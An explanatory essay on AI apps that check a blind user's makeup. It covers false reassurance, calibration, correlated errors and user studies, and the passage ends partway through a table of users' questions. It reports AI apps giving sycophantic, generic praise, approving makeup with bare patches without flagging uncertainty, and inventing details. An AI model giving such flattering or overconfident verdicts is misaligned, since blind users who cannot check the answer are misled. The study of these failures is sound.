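# Overreliance and false reassurance in AI vision apps that check a blind user's makeup and other visual tasks

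## How AI apps check a visual task for someone who cannot see it

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people use smartphone apps for visual tasks such as checking whether a shirt is clean, food has gone off, or foundation covers the whole face. The term BLV includes people with no sight and people whose sight is too limited for the task at hand. The user photographs the object or points a live camera at it and asks a question, and the phone reads an AI model's answer aloud. Many of these answers are useful, but some are wrong, and a wrong "all fine" is hard for the user to catch because they turned to the app for lack of another way to look.

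A woman who is totally blind might apply cream foundation with her fingers before work, hold her phone at arm's length, take a photo with the front camera and ask an AI app, "Is it even?" A few seconds later, the app replies that her foundation looks smooth and natural. She can then leave for work, ask a narrower question about her jaw or the sides of her nose, or send the photo to a friend. If she has missed a patch under her chin, just outside the frame, the app's answer doesn't alert her to it, and her fingers may not find it either. If she leaves, a colleague may tell her about the patch, or she may never find out.

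Her question is typical. Li, Oharazawa and colleagues (2025), in *More than One Step at a Time*, watched 15 women do their makeup over Zoom and sorted the questions they raised. Five of the women were totally blind and the rest were legally blind. Requests to confirm that a step had worked were the most common (10), followed by questions about colour (7) and about placement, symmetry and quantity (6 each). Some questions were very specific, such as whether one side was darker than the other, or whether there was mascara on the woman's nose or lipstick on her teeth.

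### Two kinds of app

A *dedicated checker* judges one kind of task. For makeup, the main example is the Voice-enabled Makeup Assistant, which the cosmetics company Estée Lauder launched in January 2023, according to Disability:IN, an American disability-inclusion organisation. The user chooses foundation, eyeshadow or lipstick, and the app runs a fixed routine, which Ingber describes in *A review of EL VMA, an AI Powered Makeup Checker app*. Spoken instructions explain how to hold the phone and position the head, and a sound plays when the camera finds the face. The app scans the face, then either approves the makeup or names a place to fix, such as the lower right corner of the lip. The user touches up that spot and the app scans again, until it finds nothing to correct.

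Estée Lauder's app scans the face in sections, according to NewBeauty's *Estée Lauder Introduces Innovative App Empowering the Visually Impaired*. Lamia Drew, the company's director of inclusive technology, told the magazine that her team trained the software on thousands of images across the Fitzpatrick scale, a classification of skin tones, and added 50,000 more once testing began. The American product page, *Voice-enabled Makeup Assistant*, lists uniformity (whether the product is equally dense throughout), boundaries (whether it stops where it should, such as at the edge of the lip) and coverage (whether it reaches everywhere it was meant to go) as the qualities the software assesses. On its British page, Estée Lauder adds symmetry and says the app does not match shades, so an even foundation in the wrong colour would pass.

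Much of an ordinary makeup routine falls outside that short list. Of the 15 women whom Li and colleagues observed, 11 wore blush and nine wore mascara, and the app checks neither. Ingber reports that even within its three products, the app supports only full-coverage foundation and works best with high-contrast pink or red lipstick.

A *visual interpretation app* has no such list. It uses a general *vision-language model*, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text, to describe a photo or live video and answer whatever the user asks about it. A prominent example is Be My AI, part of Be My Eyes, an app that also connects blind users with sighted volunteers by video. According to the company's help page, *Using Be My AI*, the user takes a picture, Be My Eyes sends it to OpenAI, and a description comes back. Choosing "Ask more" opens a chat where the user can ask follow-up questions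 or add photos. The software should ask for a new picture if the first is out of focus, badly centred or too dark, and the chat includes a button for calling a volunteer. However, the app gives no live help with aiming. Henshaws' *Be My AI*, a guide from a British sight-loss charity, warns that a user may not know what she has photographed until the description arrives, and may need several attempts.

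The dedicated checker goes through its criteria without being asked, but it cannot report lipstick on the teeth. With the general model, the user can ask about teeth or anything else in the frame, but has to decide what to check. A question like "Is it even?" doesn't specify which parts of the face to check or how much unevenness matters, and a fluent answer may not make either clear.

### What makers offered in late 2026, and what they warned against

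Estée Lauder's British page still offered the iPhone version of its app in August 2026, but the app shows little sign of upkeep. AppGoblin's tracking page, *Voice-enabled Makeup Assistant*, dates the last iPhone update to 28 May 2024 and lists nothing for the Android version after 8 January 2024. AppGoblin estimates that the app has about 48 monthly active users on iPhone and nine on Android. These figures are rough, but if they are close, the general-purpose apps probably get far more makeup questions than the specialist one.

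CosmeticsDesign's *Estée Lauder Companies wins Innovation Award for inclusive beauty tech* (2025) quotes Lynda Pak, an Estée Lauder executive, as saying that the app lets people apply makeup independently and confidently "without the need for another person". The FAQ on the British page explains what to do if the assistant repeats itself or ignores commands, but not what to do if its verdict is wrong.

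Be My Eyes is much more forthcoming about error. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), in force for all users since March, warn that Be My AI can make mistakes and "hallucinate". They forbid users from relying on it in emergencies, to read a prescription dosage, to find allergens in food, in place of a cane or guide dog, or as the only basis for an action that could harm someone. A separate safety list rules out using it to cross the street. Neither list mentions appearance, which is reasonable because smudged eyeshadow doesn't injure anyone. Someone checking her makeup therefore has only the general advice to evaluate the answer's accuracy, with a human reviewer if necessary, "particularly if there is any doubt", but she has no reason to doubt the app when it confidently and mistakenly tells her that her makeup "looks even".

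Because of an Illinois law on biometric scanning, Be My Eyes does not let Be My AI describe faces for users in that state. They can still ask about their clothes, but they cannot use it to check their makeup.

On 1 October 2026, Google launched Guided Vision, a mode of its voice assistant Gemini Live for Android phones. It works on live video and can ask the user to pan right, tilt down or step back when it needs a better view, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*. Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026) lists five kinds of task that Google offers it for: reading fine print, finding objects, describing and matching colours and patterns (a shirt with trousers, for example), exploring a room, and conversing in several languages. The list does not include makeup, though a user could still point the camera at her face.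 Google developed the feature with Aira, a company whose paid agents describe what a customer's camera shows. Aira's interpreters spent tens of thousands of hours on training data, and more than 1,000 of its volunteers tested the model. Google's warning, like that of Be My Eyes, is about physical safety. The company tells users not to rely on Guided Vision for navigation or for detecting obstacles, and not to give up their canes for it, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру* (2026), which also mentions a comparable Apple feature, VoiceOver Live Recognition.

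Other products have similar features. Microsoft's Seeing AI was among the apps that the women in Li and colleagues' study used. Envision (2026), which also makes visual interpretation apps, announced in April that it was working with Google and the chip designer Arm to describe scenes and answer visual questions on the phone itself, so a user might not have to send a photo of her face to a server. Vision Australia, a service organisation for blind people, has drawn attention to "AI mirrors", apps that comment on makeup, outfit, hair and face shape. It adds that researchers are studying how these apps may affect body image.

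### Touch, friends and hired eyes

All 15 women in Li and colleagues' study asked other people, so none depended on an app alone. Eleven used touch or memory, eight used general-purpose AI apps, and four used trial and error. Touch is always available and works well for some things. One woman chose cream foundation because she could feel whether she had blended it properly. But touch can't be used to check whether the two sides of a face match or whether one eye has more shadow than the other, and those are among the flaws a sighted person is likely to notice first.

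The women trusted human feedback most. One asks her sister after every step. Another consults AI but always sends the picture to a friend first, and a third returns to the same assistant at a Chanel counter, who already knows her tastes. When nobody familiar is available, people can use *remote sighted assistance*, which is help by video or photo from a sighted volunteer, as on Be My Eyes, or from a paid agent, as on Aira. *It Feels Like Taking a Gamble* (2022), an earlier study of makeup and visual impairment, found that people turned to these services when family and friends were away, and called for automatic feedback to reduce the effort. McDonnall's *Remote Sighted Assistance App Use and Thoughts About “Sighted” Assistance* describes a 2023 survey in which most of the blind and low-vision respondents used such an app in daily life.

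Independence is the reason people give most forcefully for using software. Hannah Chadwick, who helped Estée Lauder develop its app, told an interviewer that the hardest part of makeup was having to get people to check it every time. As a teenager she would spend ages in the bathroom, grow frustrated and ask someone else to do it for her. Drew's team heard from users who sent selfies to a trusted person and worried about being a bother. Candour is another reason, since a friend may be too kind to mention a blotch. One of Li and colleagues' participants said, "If I'm doing it wrong, I need someone to tell me."

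An app can also be quicker to consult than a person. A sister may be asleep at six in the morning, and calling someone between steps is cumbersome, so most of the women sought human feedback only after finishing the whole face, when a mistake is harder to correct. An app can in principle give feedback after each step, but this does not always save time. One woman described putting on mascara, checking it with Be My AI, calling Aira if she still needed to, and then asking someone in person anyway.

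Privacy needs more qualification than the other usual reasons for using an app instead of a sighted volunteer. An app spares the user from showing half-finished makeup to a stranger, and Be My Eyes records its volunteer calls. But a photo sent to Be My AI goes to both OpenAI and Be My Eyes, and under the terms of service Be My Eyes may use it to improve its own services.

### Terms for the ways a check can fail

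In *task verification*, a user asks whether something they have just done came out as intended. For example, a woman who has just put on foundation might ask, "Is it even?" Asking which of two tubes is the foundation would instead be object identification.

The app's answer can be wrong in two ways. *False reassurance* is telling the user that the result is fine when it has a flaw, for example "your foundation is even" when her chin is bare. A *false alarm* is reporting a flaw that is not there, such as a smudge on a clean cheek, which may lead her to wipe off good work. A false alarm at least prompts her to feel the spot or ask someone, whereas after false reassurance she usually stops checking. A *vague confirmation* is general approval that does not say what the app checked. The standard example is "Looks great", which may be true, but she cannot tell from it whether the app checked her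 jawline.

Three more terms describe how a model behaves. A *hallucination* is a detail the model reports that is not in the image, such as neat eyeliner on a user who is wearing none. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of people using Be My AI, records invented details like this alongside subjective judgements about fashion. *Sycophancy* is a tendency to agree with or please the user even when that makes the answer less accurate. For example, she asks, "My blush matches on both sides, doesn't it?" and the app says yes, though it would not have said so in reply to a neutral question. *Abstention* is declining to answer because the image does not contain enough evidence. If her chin is in shadow, an abstaining app says it cannot judge the foundation there and asks for another photo.

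The last two terms concern how far to believe an answer. *Calibration* is how closely confidence, whether the app states it or the user feels it, matches how often the answer is right. If a well-calibrated app says it is "90 per cent sure" that the foundation is even on each of a hundred faces, it should be even on about 90 of them. *Overreliance* is acting on an app's answer more than its accuracy on that task justifies, as when a woman goes straight to a job interview because an app that often misses bare patches said her foundation was even. Ingber found the Estée Lauder app better at lipstick than at foundation, so a woman who trusts it equally for both could be relying on it sensibly for her lips but too heavily for the rest of her face.

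## What theory says a report of "looks fine" is worth

Whether a woman relies too heavily on her app depends on how often the makeup it approves has a flaw. Medical statistics has a standard way to handle the same problem when a screening test comes back negative. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, describe a test by its sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. In a makeup check, low sensitivity means more false reassurance and low specificity means more false alarms.

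### The chance of a flaw after a pass

Let *a* be the share of a user's makeup jobs that have a flaw. Let *s* be the chance that the app reports a flaw that is there (its sensitivity), and *c* the chance that it passes a good job (its specificity). The jobs that the app passes fall into two groups: flawed jobs it missed, which make up a(1 − s) of all jobs, and good jobs it rightly passed, which make up (1 − a)c. The chance of a flaw after a pass is the first group's share of the two together:

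$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{a(1-s)}{a(1-s) + (1-a)c}$$

This is one minus what Monaghan and colleagues call the negative predictive value, the chance that a patient with a negative result is healthy.

Suppose that 30% of a woman's makeup jobs have a flaw, and that her app catches 60% of flaws and passes 90% of good jobs. These numbers are invented and do not describe any real app. Over 100 jobs they give:

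| | App reports a flaw | App passes the job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed jobs | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Good jobs | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Of the 75 jobs that the app passes, 12 have a flaw, so 16% of its approvals are wrong. The app is still of some use, because her chance of a flaw was 30% before she asked.

The chance that a flaw remains after the app says "looks fine" also depends on how likely the user was to make a mistake. If she has worn the same foundation for twenty years and gets it wrong one time in ten, the app's approval leaves a 5% chance of a flaw. If she is trying winged eyeliner for the first time and has a 60% chance of a mistake, the same app's approval leaves a 40% chance.

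Suppose an app says "looks great" to everyone. It catches no flaws (s = 0) and passes every good job (c = 1), so the formula returns *a*. She had a 30% chance of a flaw before she asked and has a 30% chance afterwards, so the praise carries no information. The same is true of any app that passes flawed jobs as often as good ones. An app that praises everyone would still be right 70% of the time, which could look respectable in a review. Real products can come close to this. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025), a blind user of ChatGPT's live video said, "The feedback is always positive."

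A developer can make an app stricter, but it will usually raise more false alarms. Monaghan and colleagues give an example from a measure used to decide which men need a prostate biopsy. Lowering the cut-off from 0.15 to 0.08 raised the share of significant cancers detected from 72% to 98%, but reduced the share of men without significant cancer who were correctly cleared from 57% to 16%. That many false alarms may be acceptable when looking for cancer. A makeup app with the same error rates would catch 98% of bare patches but also flag 84% of good jobs, and few people would tolerate that when getting ready for work.

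### What a second check adds

If she asks a second app and it also passes her makeup, the 16% replaces *a* in the formula. If the second app is as accurate as the first, the chance of a flaw falls to about 8%. This assumes that the two apps' errors are independent, meaning that the second app is no more likely to miss a flaw when the first one has missed it.

That is hard to arrange. If she sends both apps the same photo and her chin is outside the frame, neither can detect the bare patch there. If the second app repeats all the first one's mistakes, the chance stays at 16%, however confidently its answer is worded.

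Most pairs of apps probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the overlap. If two checkers miss flaws at rates m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

One study tested 15 language models on true-or-false claims. With one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two came from the same family.

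The table shows the invented makeup example with each of those two correlations. Except where stated, the second checker is as accurate as the first, and the correlation applies to both false alarms and misses.

| Second checker, which also passes the makeup | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|
| App that repeats the first one's mistakes | 16% |
| App with a correlation of 0.36 | 11% |
| App with a correlation of 0.26 | 10% |
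| App with independent errors | 8% |
| App with a correlation of 0.26 that catches 80% of flaws | 6% |
| Sighted friend with independent errors who is right 95% of the time | 1% |

Better models may not solve the problem of overlapping errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance, and more accurate models had more errors in common even when different companies made them. Those were text questions, but *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three separately trained vision-language models ignored the picture and confidently gave the same wrong answer. Adding more apps may not help either, because no way of combining them can correct a case that all of them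 get wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that on open-ended maths, coding and science questions, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlation between pairs of models would predict.

Asking the same app again about the same photo provides even weaker evidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to science and maths questions and found that a model's consistency was only a weak sign that it was right. The most consistent leading model was overconfident without being more accurate. A new photo, taken from another angle or by a window, at least gives the app a chance to catch a flaw that the first photo hid.

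### When another check is worth the trouble

A user should seek another check when the chance of a flaw, multiplied by the harm of missing it, exceeds the burden of checking again. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses similar reasoning for the choice between an AI's answer and a person's own, where the person should follow whichever has the higher expected payoff.

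After one report of "looks fine" in the worked example, the chance of a flaw is 16%, so another check is worthwhile if missing a flaw would be more than about six times as bad for her as the trouble of checking. Calling her sister may not be worth it before a trip to the corner shop, but it probably is before a job interview. That judgment is hers to make, because some people barely mind a blotch and others find it painful to ask for help yet again. Eating food that has gone off can make someone ill, so a much smaller chance of error justifies asking a person.

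The simple rule assumes the second check would certainly find the flaw. If it might not, she should also multiply by the share of the remaining flaws it would catch. That share is zero for an app that repeats the first one's mistakes, so consulting it isn't worth the few seconds it takes.

### How trust outruns accuracy

To use this rule she needs to know how often the app's approvals are wrong, and her own experience is a poor guide. Suppose she discovers one wrong approval in five, perhaps because a colleague mentions it. Of every 100 approvals, 16 are wrong, but she hears about only three, so the approvals seem 97% reliable instead of 84%. If she uses 3% in the decision rule, she will ask for a check only when a missed flaw would be about 30 times as bad as the trouble of checking, although she should ask at about six times. Even the app that approves everyone would seem 94% reliable to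 her.

She is also likely to misjudge which mistakes the app makes, because a false alarm prompts her to check and a false pass does not. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes the same problem in medical research as verification bias. If doctors confirm only the positive results, the missed cases stay hidden and the test seems more sensitive than it is. In the worked example, the app makes 12 false passes and seven false alarms in 100 jobs. If she discovers all the false alarms but only one false pass in five, she knows of seven false alarms and two or three misses. She could reasonably conclude that most of the app's errors are false alarms, when most are false passes. She would also think it catches 88% of flaws, when it catches 60%.

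*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people use autopilots, factory controllers and other machines, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. Reliance tends to be appropriate when trust matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads people to use a machine where it fails, and too little leads them to reject one that would help. Trust should also rise and fall with the machine's ability, not just match it on average, and it should be specific to the function and the moment. A woman might sensibly trust an app to read the shade name on a tube but not to compare her two eyebrows, or trust it by a window but not under a dim bathroom bulb.

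In most of the research that Lee and See review, operators could see faults. Their trust fell after a fault and recovered gradually, and they could learn to work around predictable faults. But Lee and See also warn that people may monitor a highly trusted machine less, so that their trust keeps growing despite occasional faults. A blind user's trust can grow in the same way without any carelessness on her part. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes complacency as monitoring a machine less than one should, which assumes that the person could monitor it. Telling someone who cannot see her foundation to pay closer attention to the app's errors is little use unless she has another source of information.

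People who can't observe a machine's performance have to base their trust on something else. Lee and See list its stated purpose, an understanding of how it works, its reputation and how polite it seems. An app with a warm voice, made for blind people and recommended by friends, may give a user all of these reasons to trust it, but none of them shows how often it misses a bare patch.

An experiment shows how much feedback affects trust in an AI adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students AI advice on five reasoning questions. The AI was right on the first four questions for some students and wrong on all four for others. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer the student had confidently given. Among students who learned the right answer after each question, 67% of those whose AI had been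 right gave in to it, compared with 21% of those whose AI had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

These students held a conversation with an AI that was trying to persuade them, which a makeup app does not do. Others saw only a one-line recommendation, which is closer to an app's short verdict. They followed it less often, but the pattern was the same: 25% against 6% with feedback, and 19% against 16% without. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students' willingness to follow the AI started high and showed no systematic change. If blind users behave in the same way, an app has their trust from the start, without a run of apparent successes, and keeps it as long as they don't discover its failures. However, the students were answering text questions, and those in the earlier experiment got no feedback, while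 someone checking her makeup usually gets a little.

According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians sometimes accept a machine's advice and stop looking for other evidence. This effect is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal, which is similar to an app telling a blind user that their makeup "looks fine".

People can also trust a machine too little. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids, perhaps because they expect perfection. Lee and See add that a machine's worst behaviour tends to shape trust in it. A woman who learns after an interview that her foundation stopped at her jaw may delete the app and give up the real drop from 30% to 16%. Trust doesn't reliably settle at the right level, because hidden errors raise it and a memorable error can lower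 it.

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that a makeup job either has a flaw or doesn't. That works for a bare patch, but whether blush is too heavy is partly a matter of taste, so an app can't be wrong about it in the same sense. Giving feedback may also affect trust differently on questions of taste. In three experiments, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) found that when a question had a correct answer, people who gave feedback to a system came to trust it less, even if it then improved. Feedback didn't have this effect on matters of opinion.

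An app will probably catch a large smear more often than a faint line, so the flaws it misses may be milder than average and matter less. The exception is a flaw outside the photo, which the app will miss whatever its size.

Some answers are neither a clear pass nor a clear report of a flaw. An app may abstain, or it may answer a question about the jaw with "You look great!" For medical tests, Pavlou and colleagues recommend reporting unclear results separately and, for a cautious estimate, counting them as errors, because leaving them out makes a test look better than it is. By that standard, a vague compliment shouldn't count as a correct pass just because the makeup was fine.

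The most serious simplification is to give an app a single sensitivity. Pavlou and colleagues call the variation in a test's performance across groups of patients spectrum bias, and a makeup app's performance may vary in the same way with lighting and skin tone. Suppose the example app catches 80% of flaws in daylight and 40% under a bathroom lamp. If the user checks her makeup equally often in both, the app catches 60% overall, but the chance of a flaw after a pass is 9% in daylight and 22% under the lamp. She can reduce that chance by moving to a window. If the same gap were between lighter and darker skin, a woman in the group for whom the app worked less well would face the 22% chance after every pass, and the app's published average would not show the difference.

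## Makeup checks observed in app tests and in users' homes

In the worked example, the imaginary app had a 60% chance of catching a flaw. Tests of real makeup checkers are too small to estimate the real rate, since most involve one person or a handful of photos. But they show that the same app can judge lipstick well and foundation badly, and they record what its mistakes sound like to the person relying on it.

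### Foundation, eye shadow and lipstick in one app

In autumn 2024 *AccessWorld*, the magazine of the American Foundation for the Blind, published Ingber's test of the Estée Lauder app. She used an iPhone 13 Mini and deliberately left flaws in her makeup. She tried both a ring light, which the app recommends, and ordinary compact fluorescent lighting. The ring light gave better results, but under both lights she needed many attempts to get a proper scan, even after the app had signalled that it had detected her face.

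In one test, she wore powder foundation but put none on her nose or chin. The app told her that her foundation looked great. Powder was outside the app's scope, but the app assessed it anyway and didn't warn her that the assessment might be wrong.

She also tried a full-coverage foundation, and again the app failed to detect that her nose and chin were bare. Estée Lauder lists coverage among the qualities the app checks, so the app failed at a task it is advertised to do. Poor framing probably doesn't explain the error, at least for the nose, which is in the middle of the face.

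Ingber deliberately misapplied eye shadow from two brands. Several times the app reported that something was blocking her eyes when nothing was, and it found her mistakes only after many attempts. Once it had a good scan, it guided her through the corrections. Her account doesn't separate failed scans from any in which the app passed the badly applied shadow. This matters because a user knows after a failed scan that she has no answer yet, but would normally stop checking after a pass. Ingber kept going because she knew the shadow was wrong.

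In Ingber's test, the app did best with lip makeup. With a Clinique lipstick and a Bobbi Brown lip gloss, it needed fewer attempts, found the places to correct and confirmed the result once she had fixed them. She still relied on a sighted person to check whether the app was right.

She also called Estée Lauder for help. Representatives on two phone lines passed her back and forth, and at least two of them didn't know the app. The app has a feedback button, but with a warning that the company won't reply. A user who finds out that the app wrongly approved their makeup has no good way to learn whether the mistake was a fluke or a known weakness.

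Only one person tested the app, on one phone in 2024, but her results may still apply to the version people can download. She used iOS 17.6.1, which Apple released in August 2024, and AppGoblin dates the app's last iPhone update to May of that year. The app could have improved since then only if Estée Lauder changed software on its own servers.

An earlier user had the opposite problem. Paige (2023), writing on AppleVis, a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, reported that the app found her foundation uneven at both temples and under both eyes. She blended it again and got the same result. A sighted person then told her that the foundation was even, and their only theory was that her many freckles had caused the error. If so, more blending would not have changed the result. Without a sighted person to check, a user might have kept blending and spoiled foundation that was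 already even.

Two women's reports can't establish an error rate, but they raise the possibility that a checker's verdict on foundation has little to do with the foundation itself.

### Why lipstick is easier for software

Lipstick usually contrasts with the skin around it and has an edge that software can measure. Foundation should match the skin, so a bare patch may look only slightly different from the covered skin beside it. This probably explains much of the gap Ingber found between lipstick and foundation.

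Ishikiriyama (2021), in *Quantitative Assessment Support for the Improvement of Facial Appearance Around the Mouth*, describes a phone app that checks only the edge of the user's lipstick. Sounds and vibrations help her centre her face and hold it straight, and the phone takes the photo automatically once she has kept still for two seconds. The software then traces the outline of the lips and the line where they meet, and measures how thick each lip appears along that line. It compares these measurements with a photo of the same person wearing lipstick applied by a teacher. A statistical model then checks whether the lipstick has gone over the lip line in any of five areas. Ishikiriyama trained the model on 480 doctored portraits, using an expert's judgment of where the overflow showed.

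Eleven visually impaired people who wore makeup daily tried the app. A teacher who specialises in makeup for visually impaired people first applied their lipstick for the reference photo. They wiped it off and put on their own, and the teacher rated it before the app gave its verdict. All 11 managed to take a usable selfie without help. For nine of them the results were:

| | App found no overflow | App reported overflow |
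|---|---|---|
| Teacher saw no noticeable overflow | 7 | 1 |
| Teacher saw overflow | 0 | 1 |

All seven of the app's passes were right, but this is weak evidence that its passes are reliable. An app whose passes were wrong 35% of the time would still get seven right in a row about one time in 20. The trial included only one flawed makeup application, so it can't show how often the app catches flaws. An app that told everyone "there is no protrusion" would also have been right for eight of the nine.

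The app detected only one flaw and reported it in the wrong place. The teacher saw lipstick over the line on both sides of the upper lip, but the app reported it at the right corner of the mouth, so the user would have started by wiping a clean spot. The table leaves out two participants because the software measured their lips wrongly. Pavlou and colleagues recommend a cautious rule for unclear medical tests that would count those two as errors, which lowers the share of right answers from 8 of 9 to 8 of 11.

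A small turn of the head can also hide a flaw. In a separate test on one woman, 2 mm of overflow on her upper lip no longer stood out clearly from the rest of the outline when her head was 8 degrees off centre. The participants' heads were up to 10 degrees off centre in their selfies, even with the sounds and vibrations to guide them.

Ishikiriyama expected few real mistakes because an earlier survey had suggested that visually impaired people seldom misapply makeup and more often worry about makeup that is fine. The thesis therefore gives equal weight to finding overflow and relieving anxiety, which is reasonable for practised wearers. But when flaws are rare, even an app that misses them is right nearly every time, so its unreliability is hard to notice.

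### Asking a general model what is wrong with a face

A general vision-language model can check a face without measuring a lip line. *BlindSpot* (Lu, 2024) explored this in a design for an "intelligent mirror" that uses GPT-4, the OpenAI model that also powered Be My AI at launch. The user first uploads a reference photo of how she normally looks, and the app compares later photos with it and reports anything unusual.

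In one test photo, a woman had smudged lipstick and smudged eyeliner. GPT-4 described where the lipstick was smudged but missed the eyeliner, and added that her appearance otherwise seemed purposeful and expressive. Lu suggests that the model couldn't tell what look she intended, whereas lipstick outside the lip line is plainly a mistake. Some eye makeup is smudged by design, and a photo alone may not show whether a smudge is deliberate, so a careful answer would mention it and ask whether she meant it.

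GPT-4 had no trouble with dirt on a face, though Lu notes that the dirt was very noticeable. It did worse with scars, which it sometimes mistook for makeup or a birthmark.

The wording of the question greatly affected the model's answers. Lu showed the model a man with food on his teeth and asked generally whether anything was wrong with his appearance, and it reported nothing unusual. When Lu asked specifically about the teeth, it reported a small piece of something green and located it correctly. Lu saw the same pattern in other trials and concluded that the model did better when the question named a part of the face. This helps users who already suspect a problem with their teeth, but those who don't will ask the general question and may be told that nothing is wrong.

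A narrow question can still produce a misleading answer. When Lu asked about the mouth and teeth in another photo, GPT-4's answer described a bit of lipstick on the teeth, but it appears from the stock photo's title to have been a particle of food. The answer also suggested a quick check in the mirror and described everything else as looking great. Lu's question hadn't mentioned that the user was blind. The paper includes no figures for how often a question about teeth makes the model report something on clean ones.

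Lu found that a reference photo made the feedback much more comprehensive. It could in principle also prevent mistakes like the one Paige suspected, since her freckles would appear in both photos. In the paper's printed example, though, GPT-4 described the new photo as "stylized and polished", identified nothing that needed cleaning up and named no differences between the two photos. The method also depends on a sound reference. If a woman's foundation always stops short of her jaw, both photos will show the gap, so an app that looks for changes will not report it.

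According to the paper's abstract, the evaluation used online and AI-generated photos that varied in lighting, focus, composition and skin colour, and it showed that BlindSpot "is able to detect irregularities in various situations". Lu does not report how many photos the evaluation used, what share of the flaws the model found, or whether it did equally well on light and dark skin. The examples show that some kinds of mistake happen, but not how often. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a current model might well catch the eyeliner.

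Even with full figures, such photos would be an easier test than a bathroom selfie. Photographers frame and light stock pictures well, and a stock picture of food in someone's teeth is meant to show the food. An image generator may produce smudges that are more obvious than real ones. No blind person took part, so the evaluation can't show how often a user's own photo would cut off her chin, or what she would do after hearing the answer.

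### From wishing for an app to using one

Most of this was not yet available a few years earlier, when *It Feels Like Taking a Gamble* drew on an analysis of 145 YouTube videos about makeup and visual impairment, from 77 channels, and later interviews with 12 women, four of them totally blind. Very few of the videos mentioned getting feedback through Be My Eyes or Aira. One interviewee wished for a system that would alert her if her lipstick went "way out" and otherwise just tell her that her makeup looked OK that day.

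The interviews also help explain why a missed flaw can matter more to a blind woman than to a sighted one. People may assume that a sighted woman with uneven blush was in a hurry. But one interviewee said that bad makeup would "signify my blindness", so hers had to be great, and she kept it simple and natural to be safe. Three others avoided being creative because they feared making a mistake.

Li and colleagues later observed women who had the apps that the earlier interviewees had wished for. The women were 23 to 65 years old, and some wore makeup daily while others wore it once every few months. Each of the 15 sessions lasted about 90 minutes. The woman did her usual makeup for half an hour, saying aloud what she was doing and what she wanted to know, and then went back over it with the researchers. Five licensed makeup artists later each watched the recordings of three women, judged the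 makeup and answered the women's questions.

One participant, a 33-year-old who has been totally blind since birth, had used two apps to check the same makeup. The Estée Lauder app responded "looks great", but Be My AI then found a spot on her forehead. Neither app detected a mistake in her eye makeup.

The apps may have disagreed about the forehead because the Estée Lauder app checks only three products, and a spot might not count as a fault in any of them. This limit may also explain why the app missed the mistake in her eye makeup, since it checks eye shadow but not the eyeliner and mascara she also wears, and the study doesn't specify which of these had gone wrong. Her second check, with Be My AI, was worth making because it found the spot, but it also missed the eye makeup mistake, even though Be My AI isn't limited to certain products.

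In her case, as with Lu's photo of the smudged lipstick and eyeliner, the software found one flaw and missed another. This error is harder to guard against than plain praise, because a correct, specific criticism gives the user good reason to think the app examined her whole face. She fixes the flaw it found and leaves more confident than if the app had only complimented her.

Other women described different failures. Be My AI told a 27-year-old that she was wearing no makeup, and she concluded, "You really have to prompt." She likes a natural look, which may be harder for a model to detect, but an app can't judge whether makeup is even if it doesn't detect it. On another occasion she suspected that she had put on too little eye shadow, and an app told her that it looked normal. That was a poor answer, since a face with hardly any eye shadow also looks normal. One woman said that apps got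 colours wrong, another said that they couldn't recognise blending under the eyes, and two complained of generic compliments when they wanted criticism. The women took empty praise as dismissive or as a reason to distrust the app.

The 27-year-old said she could rely on AI, but not completely. She would send Be My Eyes a picture and listen for whether the description mentioned her eyes. If the description mentions her eye makeup without her asking, that is some evidence that the makeup is visible, but not that it is even. The 33-year-old said she stops using an AI once she finds out it isn't giving her the right answer.

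These accounts come from what the women remembered and chose to tell. The makeup artists judged the makeup, not the apps' assessments of it, so the study has no error rate for any app. All 15 women had experience with cosmetics, and Li and colleagues point out that the study therefore leaves out people who gave up makeup because it was too inaccessible.

Asking AI about one's looks may also be less common among blind people generally. In *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a study of generative AI and visual privacy, most participants didn't use it for this. They relied on touch or called friends and family, and some used Be My AI or Aira to look for stains on their clothes. One recalled that Aira had saved her when her bra was showing. Another wanted to know whether such a tool would only report a wrinkle or a spot, or would also give its exact location and a "level of certainty".

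### What the women asked

Li and colleagues sorted the questions from the makeup sessions into 11 categories. The table gives an example of each. The last column is an inference about what a person or an AI would need to answer well, and isn't from the study.

| Subject | Example | What a good answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a step worked | "Is it applied properly?" | The effect she wanted |
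| Colour | "Does this blush look too dark?" | Light that shows colours truly, and her taste |
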